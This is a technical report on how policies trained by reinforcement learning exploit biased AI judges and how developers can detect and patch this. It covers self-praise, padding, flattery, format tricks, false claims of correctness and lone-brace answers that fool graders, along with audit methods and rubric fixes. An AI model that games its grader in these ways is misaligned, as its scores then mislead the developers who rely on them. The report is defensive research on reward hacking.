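# Fixing an exploited AI judge: revising its prompt and rubric versus retraining its weights

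## How an AI judge's score trains a model, and the two ways to correct the judge

An AI judge is a language model that scores text by following written instructions. Developers use such judges to evaluate finished models and to train new ones by reinforcement learning. In this training, a language model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely. A program can check a sum or a piece of code but not a medical explanation, an essay or a piece of advice, so for those tasks the judge's score serves as a proxy for quality. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), this practice was becoming the default for training on open-ended tasks by June 2026.

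The judge's score is an imperfect measure of how helpful an answer is. If the judge gives extra points to long or flattering answers, the model learns to write them even when they don't help the user. Developers can correct the judge by rewriting its instructions or scoring criteria, or by retraining its weights on new examples.

### From an answer to a score

The language model being trained is the *policy*, and each answer it samples during training is a *rollout*. The judge receives a prompt for every rollout. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the prompt contains the question, the policy's answer and one criterion, and the judge replies True or False. The answer earns the criterion's weight if the reply is True and nothing if it is False.

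A written list of such weighted criteria is a *rubric*. Some criteria describe things a good answer should do. A *negative criterion* describes something it should avoid, and costs the answer points when the behaviour is present. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1 like this:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

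Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller has three criteria: the answer states the maximum daily dose (weight 5), it warns about alcohol (weight 3), and it opens by praising the question (weight −2). An answer that gives the dose, omits the alcohol warning and opens with praise scores 5/10. The same answer without the praise scores 7/10.

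Some judges score each criterion separately, while others give only an overall score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge returns a verdict on every criterion in a single call, and a formula adds them up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term implicit aggregation for the other approach, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and returns one score. The choice matters when someone has to repair the judge, because only separate verdicts show which criterion raised the score of a bad answer.

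### True quality, bias and noise

Any such score is a *proxy reward*: the number that training maximises, as opposed to the quality that developers want. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score $J$ for an answer $y$ as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The first term is true quality, which nobody can observe directly. The last is noise, which raises some scores and lowers others, so most of it cancels over thousands of rollouts. The middle term is *judge bias*, which occurs when some feature of the answer raises the score whenever it appears, without raising quality. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when average bias grows during training while average true quality stalls or falls. An *exploit* is a behaviour the policy has learned because a bias rewards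 it.

Real judges do err in one direction. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with a *reference judge*, a stronger judge or panel that serves only for evaluation, as an estimate of true quality. Theirs was a panel of three frontier models. On answers to 1,000 medical questions, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B granted credit that the panel's majority refused on 37.1% of the criteria, and refused credit that the majority granted on only 1.0%. For GPT-5 the two figures were 4.4% and 3.0%, which looks much more like noise. (The panel is fallible too. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.)

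### From a score to a training signal

How much harm a judge's bias does depends on how training converts the raw scores into a signal for the policy. Much of the work on AI judges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy samples several answers to the same question, the judge scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score to get that answer's *advantage*. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

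The standard version, given in *DeepDiver* (2025), also divides by the group's standard deviation. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on a large language model, uses a related algorithm that subtracts the mean but does not divide. Either way, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, an answer's score matters only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

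For example, answers A, B, C and D have true qualities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and D ends with self-praise. Ignoring noise, the judge scores each answer at its true quality, plus 0.3 if it contains self-praise.

| Answer | True quality | Advantage if the judge were right | Judge's score | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.075 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.075 |
| C (best) | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.025 |
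| D (worst, praises itself) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | +0.125 |
| Group mean | 0.5 | | 0.575 | |

The worst answer, D, now gets the strongest upward push, five times that of the best answer, C. A and B, which did not exploit the judge, fall relative to the mean because D has raised it. Dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.083) gives roughly +1.51 for D and +0.30 for C, without changing the order of the answers.

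A much smaller bias would have been enough to make D's advantage positive. If the bonus for self-praise is $b$, the mean rises by $b/4$ and D's advantage is $-0.1 + 0.75b$, which is positive once $b$ exceeds about 0.13. At $b = 0.2$, D's score equals C's.

If all four answers praised themselves, the mean would rise by 0.3 and the advantages would return to 0, 0, +0.1 and −0.1. So a bias changes what the policy learns only when some answers in a group have the feature and others lack it. But by the time every answer contains self-praise, the policy has already learned the exploit, and training discourages any answer without it because that answer scores 0.3 lower.

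Scores can also stop distinguishing between answers because every answer receives the maximum score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, at a checkpoint 600 steps into reinforcement learning, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups. In those groups the rubric contributes no advantage, so the policy learns only from the other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty.

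### Four recurring biases

AI judges have many biases, but four recur. Each is easy to see in answers to a simple question, such as how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. A good answer is "About ten minutes."

| Bias | An answer that benefits from it |
|---|---|
| Length | "About ten minutes. Eggs are a versatile food, and cooking times can vary. In general, a firm yolk takes around ten minutes, so plan for ten minutes." |
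| Flattery | "What a thoughtful question! You clearly care about good cooking. About ten minutes." |
| Self-assessment | "About ten minutes. This response is accurate, complete and fully addresses your request." |
| Format | A heading "Overview", a heading "Timing" with one bullet point reading "ten minutes", and a heading "Conclusion". |

Length is the hardest to specify, since some questions need long answers. Under the scoring text in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), an answer gets the top mark of 7 only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it, and repetition, boilerplate and pleasantries lower the mark. Part of the problem may come from the rubric rather than the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gains from rubric training were concentrated in criteria that check whether something is present, and that these criteria were associated with answers that were longer and denser in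 claims, which judges without a rubric rated lower. Their evidence is correlational, but the mechanism is plausible because a rubric made up of "mentions X" items has no penalty for extra sentences.

Flattery and self-assessment were familiar enough by 2025 that Kimi K2's rubrics prohibit both by name. An answer may not open with a compliment such as "Good question!" or include a clause explaining why the response is good. *OPD Before RL* found answers in a real training run that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and its judge could give these high scores. Format exploits use headings, bullet points and fixed layouts that add structure but no content. Wang and colleagues deliberately inserted biases into a judge to watch a policy find them. They made the judge favor this kind of formatting, self-praise, stock phrases and particular words.

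### Three kinds of scorer

Which corrections a developer can make depends on what is doing the scoring.

A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model with a scoring prompt. G-Eval, an early and influential example, gives a capable model a handwritten rubric and has it reason through a form before it scores. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change how the judge scores, but only those who hold the model's weights, or whose provider offers fine-tuning, can retrain it.

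Other judges have had extra training in judging, including Prometheus, JudgeLM and the judge in *FairJudge* (2026), whose training aims to keep its verdicts stable when the order, length or formatting of answers changes. These models still read instructions, so a developer can revise the prompt and rubric or retrain the weights, but has to test how closely the model follows new instructions after its special training.

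A *reward model*, by contrast, learns from preference pairs, each with two answers to one question and a label for the better one. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the other's. Most reward models take a question and an answer and return a number, without reading any instructions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls such scores opaque because a number alone doesn't show why an answer received it. These models have no prompt to edit, but a developer can retrain them or add a separate penalty to their scores.

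Other papers use these terms more loosely than this report does. For example, Kimi K2's report describes a trained judge that detects unsupported factual claims sentence by sentence, and says the judge "serves as a reward model".

### Changing the text and changing the weights

An *instruction-level patch* changes the judge's prompt or rubric and leaves its weights untouched. The most direct patch edits the prompt. *OPD Before RL* regraded suspicious answers with instructions not to reward claims of correctness alone, and had the judge quote the passage that supports each criterion. A developer can also edit the rubric by adding a negative criterion, changing a criterion's weight, or rewording a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. RubricForge, the method in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), evolves a rubric's wording automatically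 while the judge stays frozen.

Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and add a separate check that lowers the final score. Kimi K2 has a "hack-check" layer that detects answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, and its training also cuts off and penalises any answer that exceeds a token budget. Such a check can be a few lines of code or a second judge with one narrow instruction, and it works even when the main scorer is a reward model.

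*Retraining* updates the weights of the judge or reward model on new examples. For the egg question, a useful example would pair the plain answer with the padded one and label the plain one better. After enough such pairs, the scorer should stop rewarding padding on questions it has never seen, with no extra text in its prompt. The two methods can be combined. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 as a judge on preference data, gave it written rubrics against praise and self-justification, and kept updating it during the run with rollouts from tasks whose answers a program could check.

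Developers can also replace the judge with another model or combine several. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small policy under five judges and found that its final scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. Averaging the judges did not beat the best single one, but giving more weight to confident judges and discarding answers on which the judges disagreed did. Replacing or combining judges exchanges one set of biases for another, and leaves open how to correct the existing judge.

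Revising the prompt is faster than retraining the judge. A new instruction takes effect at the next judge call, while retraining requires examples, a training run and a check of the new weights before they can replace the old ones. The work involved varies a great deal with how the developer gets the examples. A developer can revise the prompt even when the judge is available only through a company's interface, but retraining requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. Writing a new instruction requires no data, though testing it requires a set of answers. A longer prompt also makes each judge call more expensive, and every rollout requires at least one call. Either fix may also change scores the developer did not mean to change. Shan and Shao note that the wording and even the formatting of a rubric can shift scores, and new weights can shift them on answers unrelated to the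 original complaint.

Neither correction changes the policy itself. A policy that has learned to praise itself will keep doing so until further training on the corrected scores makes self-praise less likely, and a partial correction may not be enough to do that. In the example above, a patch that removes half of D's bonus leaves D with a score of 0.55 against a group mean of 0.5375. D's advantage is still positive (+0.0125), so training continues to reinforce the worst of the four answers, though more slowly.

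## Finding out what the judge is wrongly rewarding

Suppose a policy's answers grow longer while its score rises. The judge may be misapplying a sound rubric, or it may be correctly applying a rubric that has no penalty for padding. Retraining the judge can help only in the first case, so a developer needs to know which is happening before choosing a fix.

### Comparing the training judge with a stronger one

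The most direct check is to have a reference judge regrade the policy's answers on the same rubric. Only the judge changes, so any difference in score comes from the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues ran this check throughout four training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on medical questions and on science questions, using a weak judge in one run and a strong judge in the other for each subject. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects but costs substantially more to run.

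A rise in average score mixes real improvement with exploitation. To separate the two, they measured only what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and they listed each criterion that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of those new credits, by rubric weight, that the whole panel rejects:

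$$\text{Exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}\,U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. $N$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion at step $t$, and $U$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. For example, the policy might begin to state a painkiller's maximum daily dose (weight 5) and to add "be careful with other substances", which the training judge accepts as a warning about alcohol (weight 3). If the panel accepts the dose and unanimously rejects the warning, the exploitation rate is 3/(5+3) = 37.5%.

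| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of both weak-judge runs, the policy did not deserve most of the new credit it was earning. In the medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising almost to the end. Testing the judge before training would have given a much less alarming result, because GPT-4o-mini wrongly granted credit on only 10.3% of all medical criteria when it graded the untrained policy's answers. That figure is a share of all criteria rather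 than of new credit, so the two can't be compared directly, but training also selects for the answers that the judge gets wrong.

Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, were consistent with this. The policy trained under the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

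The policy's small size doesn't seem to explain the result. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored these larger policies higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. However, even 32 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, and they trained each configuration only once.

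The panel is a more serious limit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with human experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts, using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2. By this measure the strong judge was about as good as the panel auditing it, so some of its 15–21% of "wrong" credits may be ordinary disagreement between equally skilled graders. Such disagreement would not explain a rate that grows from 39% to 65%. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades answers that a policy has optimised against a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes an experiment in which policies trained under reasoning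 judges also fooled the stronger evaluation judge.

Comparing scores can also mislead when true quality does not rise. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The rewards came from judges that did not see the correct answer, and these judges accepted more and more answers. One judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's test answers to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge.

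Wang then repeated the training, using the correct answers instead of the judges to assign reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were at fault in that case. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so a perfect judge might not have improved its accuracy either. A developer who sees quality stall should run a similar control where the task allows it, or at least read the answers, before blaming the judge.

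### What the judge's mistakes have in common

Once a reference judge has flagged wrong credits, a developer needs to know why the training judge granted them. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then wrote one sentence on the structural reason for the error. These sentences fell into three groups of similar size (the examples here are made up).

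| Failure mode | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and the time between doses. The answer gives only the dose. |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that alcohol raises the risk of liver damage. The answer says only to avoid alcohol. |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the maximum daily dose. The answer discusses dosage in general. |

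All three errors are forms of leniency rather than a preference for flattery or headings. They reward a policy for mentioning many things loosely, which may be one reason training under lenient judges produces long answers. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and at every stage of training.

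In the largest subgroup, 32.9% of all cases, the judge checked only one part of a criterion that required two. The grading prompt already told the judge to return true only if every part of a criterion holds, so repeating that instruction seems unlikely to help much. Splitting the criterion into two items, so that the judge checks one part at a time, looks more promising, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it.

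### A check that needs no second judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also proposed the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubric. The policy first writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its system prompt. The developer then computes how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

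$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $o$ is an answer the policy wrote with the rubric in its prompt, $x$ is the question, $C$ is the rubric, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because an answer written to a rubric is less likely when the rubric is not in the prompt. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as it does with it.

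The measure works because even a weakly trained policy writes good answers when it can see the criteria. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, while the policy's ordinary answers, written without the criteria, never scored above 0.38. The rubric-guided answers are therefore a stable target, and the ordinary answers stop approaching it if training teaches the policy to fool the judge.

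In all four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of when the score did. Under the weak judges, the gap levelled off or reversed mid-run, when nothing in the training judge's own score indicated a problem. The gap peaked at the same step as the panel's score for the 14-billion-parameter policy and 75 steps before it for the 32-billion-parameter one.

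The gap shows when the policy has stopped improving, but not which behaviour is to blame. It also can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out, because it measures progress towards the rubric. A developer could use it to decide when to pay for the panel.

### Separating judge error from rubric omission

A rubric can fail even when the judge applies it perfectly. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the policy's answers from before and after training, first using the rubric and then without it. In the second comparison, the panel rated completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score. The researchers ran this test on the medical run with the strong judge, in which few of the credits were wrong.

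The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall score fell by 1.02.

The makeup of the rubrics suggests why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for the absence of errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on presence items and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on absence items. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question,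 longer ones tended to satisfy more presence items (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relationship with success on absence items.

The imbalance is easy to create because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer contains, but can hardly list every way an answer might be bloated or subtly false. Negative criteria are the obvious remedy, and the next section covers how to write them.

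The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the "rubric-free" judges still received instructions. Their prompt defined conciseness as a dimension and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Another prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained policy. However, all three panel members agreed on the direction of the preference, and the fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

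A stronger judge helps with omissions to some extent. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in the medical runs, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in the science runs. But even in the science run with the strong judge, the best of the four, the trained policy beat its untrained version on only 37.6% of questions when judges compared them without a rubric. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from these results that a better judge does not repair a badly specified rubric.

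The outcome of the two comparisons points to a correction:

| Strong judges with the rubric | Strong judges without the rubric | Likely fault | Where to make the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse credit that the training judge gave | Rate the answer low | The training judge misapplies the criteria | The judge's prompt, its weights, or a different judge |
| Confirm the credit | Rate the answer low | The rubric leaves out the fault | The rubric |
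| Confirm the credit | Rate the answer high | Probably none | Nothing to correct |

An outside benchmark that also uses a rubric can't replace the second comparison. HealthBench scores rose under the strong judge, but when judges without a rubric compared answers to HealthBench questions, they rated the trained policy 0.24 points below the untrained one. HealthBench's rubrics also favour presence, by 76.1% to 22.5%.

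### Which biases turn into exploits

A real judge has many biases at once, so it's hard to tell which one caused a given exploit. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by building a training environment, CHERRL, in which they add one known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores the answer against the rubric. A second copy checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, and if it does, the answer gets a bonus of 0.5. The score without the bonus serves as the estimate of true quality.

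They used four features, each rewarded by a different bias. The lexical bias rewarded particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free". The tone bias rewarded warm, reassuring closings, the self-praise bias rewarded remarks on the answer's own quality, and the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the biased and clean scores had passed one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed another. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

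| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The bonus was the same size in every run, so something else must explain why one exploit took 68 steps and another 478. Wang and colleagues point to the odds ratio, which measures whether a feature is associated with good answers before hacking starts. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. If 5% of good answers praise themselves and 9% of poor answers do, the odds are 5/95 and 9/91, and the ratio is 0.53.

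Within each dataset, onset came later when the ratio was lower. This is probably because ordinary training makes good answers more frequent, along with any feature that tends to accompany them. Self-praise mostly appeared in poor answers, so training at first discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly, but the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

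No hacking appeared in two of the eight settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy so rarely wrote a warm closing to a formatting task, or a rigid template for a medical question, that training had nothing to reinforce. Hacking might have appeared in a longer run, so a judge may be biased even if no hacking shows up during training.

With the lexical bias on HealthBench, a smaller bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. Hacking appeared at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5, and at step 133 with 0.3. A partial fix that cut the bonus by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3, would therefore have delayed hacking by about 40 steps.

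The policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 when trained without the added bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained without the bias scored 8.5. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the hacked model, which may have scored higher because the benchmark's judge shares the bias.

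The clean score in CHERRL has a similar weakness. The same model, Qwen3.5-27B, produces both the clean and biased scores, so any bias it already has counts as quality. Two of the researchers regraded outputs from 24 sampled evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is tolerable compared with a bonus of 0.5, but it could hide a small bias.

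### Reading the training log

Outside such an experiment, a developer has no clean score to subtract, only the training log, which records each question and answer with its training step and score. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches this log for when hacking begins, without access to the clean score or the injected bias. It can read answers from any step, count words and features, run its own Python analyses and keep a list of hypotheses.

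A person could copy the method the agent used in its successful searches. The agent sampled early, middle and late steps, noticed a feature that had become common, and counted that feature at a range of steps to find where it began to rise. Then it read closely around that point. In a failed search during development, the agent compared only the first and last steps, and it put the onset at step 631 when the actual onset was at step 116.

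Across the six hacked runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference onsets by 120 steps in total. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, and the feature spread so gradually there that the onset could be anywhere from step 301 to 443. General-purpose coding agents given the same log missed by 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that checked a fixed sample of steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

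The agent's explanations were less reliable than its dates. In the HealthBench run where the bonus rewarded "feel free" closings, one version of the agent labelled the exploit length inflation and another labelled it self-praise, although both cited the phrase as evidence. A patch based on the first label would have penalised long answers while still rewarding the phrase. The developer should therefore base the patch on the quoted evidence, not the label.

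All six test runs contained an exploit, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate. Each run also had only one bias, which left visible traces in the wording or layout. The kind of leniency Mahmoud and colleagues found would be harder to spot, because the log doesn't show that a loosely worded alcohol warning should have earned no credit.

### Which loophole to close first

An audit may find more loopholes than a developer can fix at once. Starting with whatever fools the judge most often is often the wrong order. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a different rule, which predicts that the first loophole exploited will be the one with the highest *exposure*, a measure that combines how often the judge wrongly accepts a pattern with how often the policy produces it.

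$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in the reported runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the false-positive rate, or how often the judge accepts the pattern as correct. Exposure is therefore the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step at the start of training.

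Lyu and colleagues used judges that checked the policy's answers to mathematics problems against reference answers. Such judges sometimes accept absurd replies, like a lone opening brace or a bare assurance that the answer is correct. The researchers tested 14 patterns of this kind on each of seven judges, using 471 problems, and measured the false-positive rates.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so they planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of these answers, and they made three versions of the policy so that every pattern was planted at every rate. They recorded each pattern's exposure and then did 36 training runs of 300 steps each.

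In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in 6 of those runs, and the most frequent pattern in 2. Six further runs had only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit every time. In one of these, the judge accepted a fake explanation 90% of the time and a claim of authority 61% of the time. But the policy produced the claim of authority in 2.1% of its answers and the fake explanation in only 0.6%, so the claim of authority had the higher exposure (3.3 versus 1.4), and the policy exploited it first.

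A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge graded the policy's ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one run. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original model did so on 13%.

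Every exploit appeared on hard problems. This follows from the way GRPO compares answers within a group. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This comes to about 1.9 at $q = 0.2$, which is typical of the hard problems, and about 0.7 at $q = 0.64$, which is typical of the easy ones. An accepted exploit stands out when the honest answers around it fail, so an audit should use difficult questions. The same loophole may look harmless on easy ones.

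In four of the runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by repeating an earlier run with a rule that blocked one pattern. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which was not the one the policy had exploited, did not change the outcome in either of two runs. When they blocked the exploited pattern, the policy moved to another one only 10 to 20 steps later than before. Exposure had correctly identified the new exploit in three of the four runs. In the fourth, exposure pointed to a pattern that gave the policy little advantage, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall.

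This suggests that a developer with several known loopholes should close all the high-exposure ones together, because closing only the top one delays exploitation very little. In the 36 main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became an exploit, but that figure is not a safe cut-off, even for this policy. In three of the runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern became an exploit after the first, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. The judges gave only right-or-wrong verdicts, and nobody has yet tested exposure with rubric scores. A natural adaptation would multiply a feature's frequency by the points it wrongly earns. If the rule carries over, length should rank near the top, because ordinary answers already vary in length and the policy doesn't have to discover anything new.

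Exposure is less reliable for predicting when an exploit will appear. Lyu and colleagues found that the time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, but in the six runs with two planted patterns, onset came earlier than predicted, at 62–73% of the predicted step. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and found that a policy that cheated more at the start did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. The order of the training questions, the number of rollouts per question and the learning rate also affected the timing.

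The ranking can also go out of date during training, because exposure describes the starting policy. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern became an exploit after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Once most responses in a group share an exploit, it no longer earns an advantage, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. The list should therefore include any loophole that the judge nearly always accepts, even if the policy rarely uses it at the start. A developer who patches during a run should measure exposure again on the current policy.

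## Writing the fix as an instruction or a rubric item

Suppose an audit finds that a judge gives higher scores to answers that end with self-praise, such as "This response is accurate and complete", and that this is the first loophole to close. A developer who wants to correct the judge without retraining it can write the fix as an instruction or a rubric item, and that choice matters as much as the wording.

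### Four forms of patch

| Form | Sample wording against self-praise | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | "Disregard any sentence about the answer's own quality. Score the rest." | Estimate the score without those sentences |
| Penalise | "Lower the score of any answer that comments on its own quality." | Find the behaviour and choose a deduction |
| Negative criterion | "The answer contains a sentence about its own accuracy, completeness or helpfulness." (weight −3) | Reply True or False |
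| Veto | The same sentence, but code sets the whole score to zero if the reply is True | Reply True or False, with very few false alarms |

A judge that can't fully ignore self-praise will remove only part of the bonus for it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a smaller bonus delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Even an instruction that works perfectly only brings the bonus to zero, so training stops encouraging self-praise but doesn't discourage it. An instruction to ignore a feature therefore suits a bias that the developer finds before the policy learns to exploit it. It is also a weak remedy for length bias, because extra sentences often contain extra facts, and a rubric that mostly rewards the presence of facts will give credit for them even if the prompt tells the judge to ignore length.

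An instruction to "penalise" a behaviour discourages it but leaves the size of the deduction to the judge. The same instruction may lower one answer's score by 0.05 and another's by 0.5, and the training log doesn't show the size of the deduction. The judge may also apply the rule where it doesn't belong, for example by penalising a cover letter for praising its writer, or a reply for praising a user's poem when the user asked what works in it. "I'm not certain this dose is safe for children" is, strictly, a comment on the answer's own reliability, and a judge that penalises it will train the policy to leave out honest warnings.

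With a negative criterion, the judge only has to decide whether the behaviour is present, and code subtracts a fixed amount if it is. The log shows how often the criterion fired and on which answers, so a developer can find the false alarms. The most damaging mistake is to word the criterion so that it doesn't match the sign of its weight. In the reward formula from the first section, True on a negative criterion means that the behaviour is present. If the developer writes "The answer does not open by praising the question" and gives it a weight of −2, the judge will correctly reply True for an answer without the praise, and the formula will deduct points. In the painkiller example, the answer without praise would fall from 7/10 to 5/10, and the answer with praise would rise from 5/10 to 7/10.

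Published prompts word their criteria differently. Criteria in *Eat Your Precision* begin "A unit should not", where a unit is a piece of the answer. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which derives criteria from experts' inline comments, forbids "should" statements and requires each criterion to describe the fault itself. Either wording works if the scoring code matches it.

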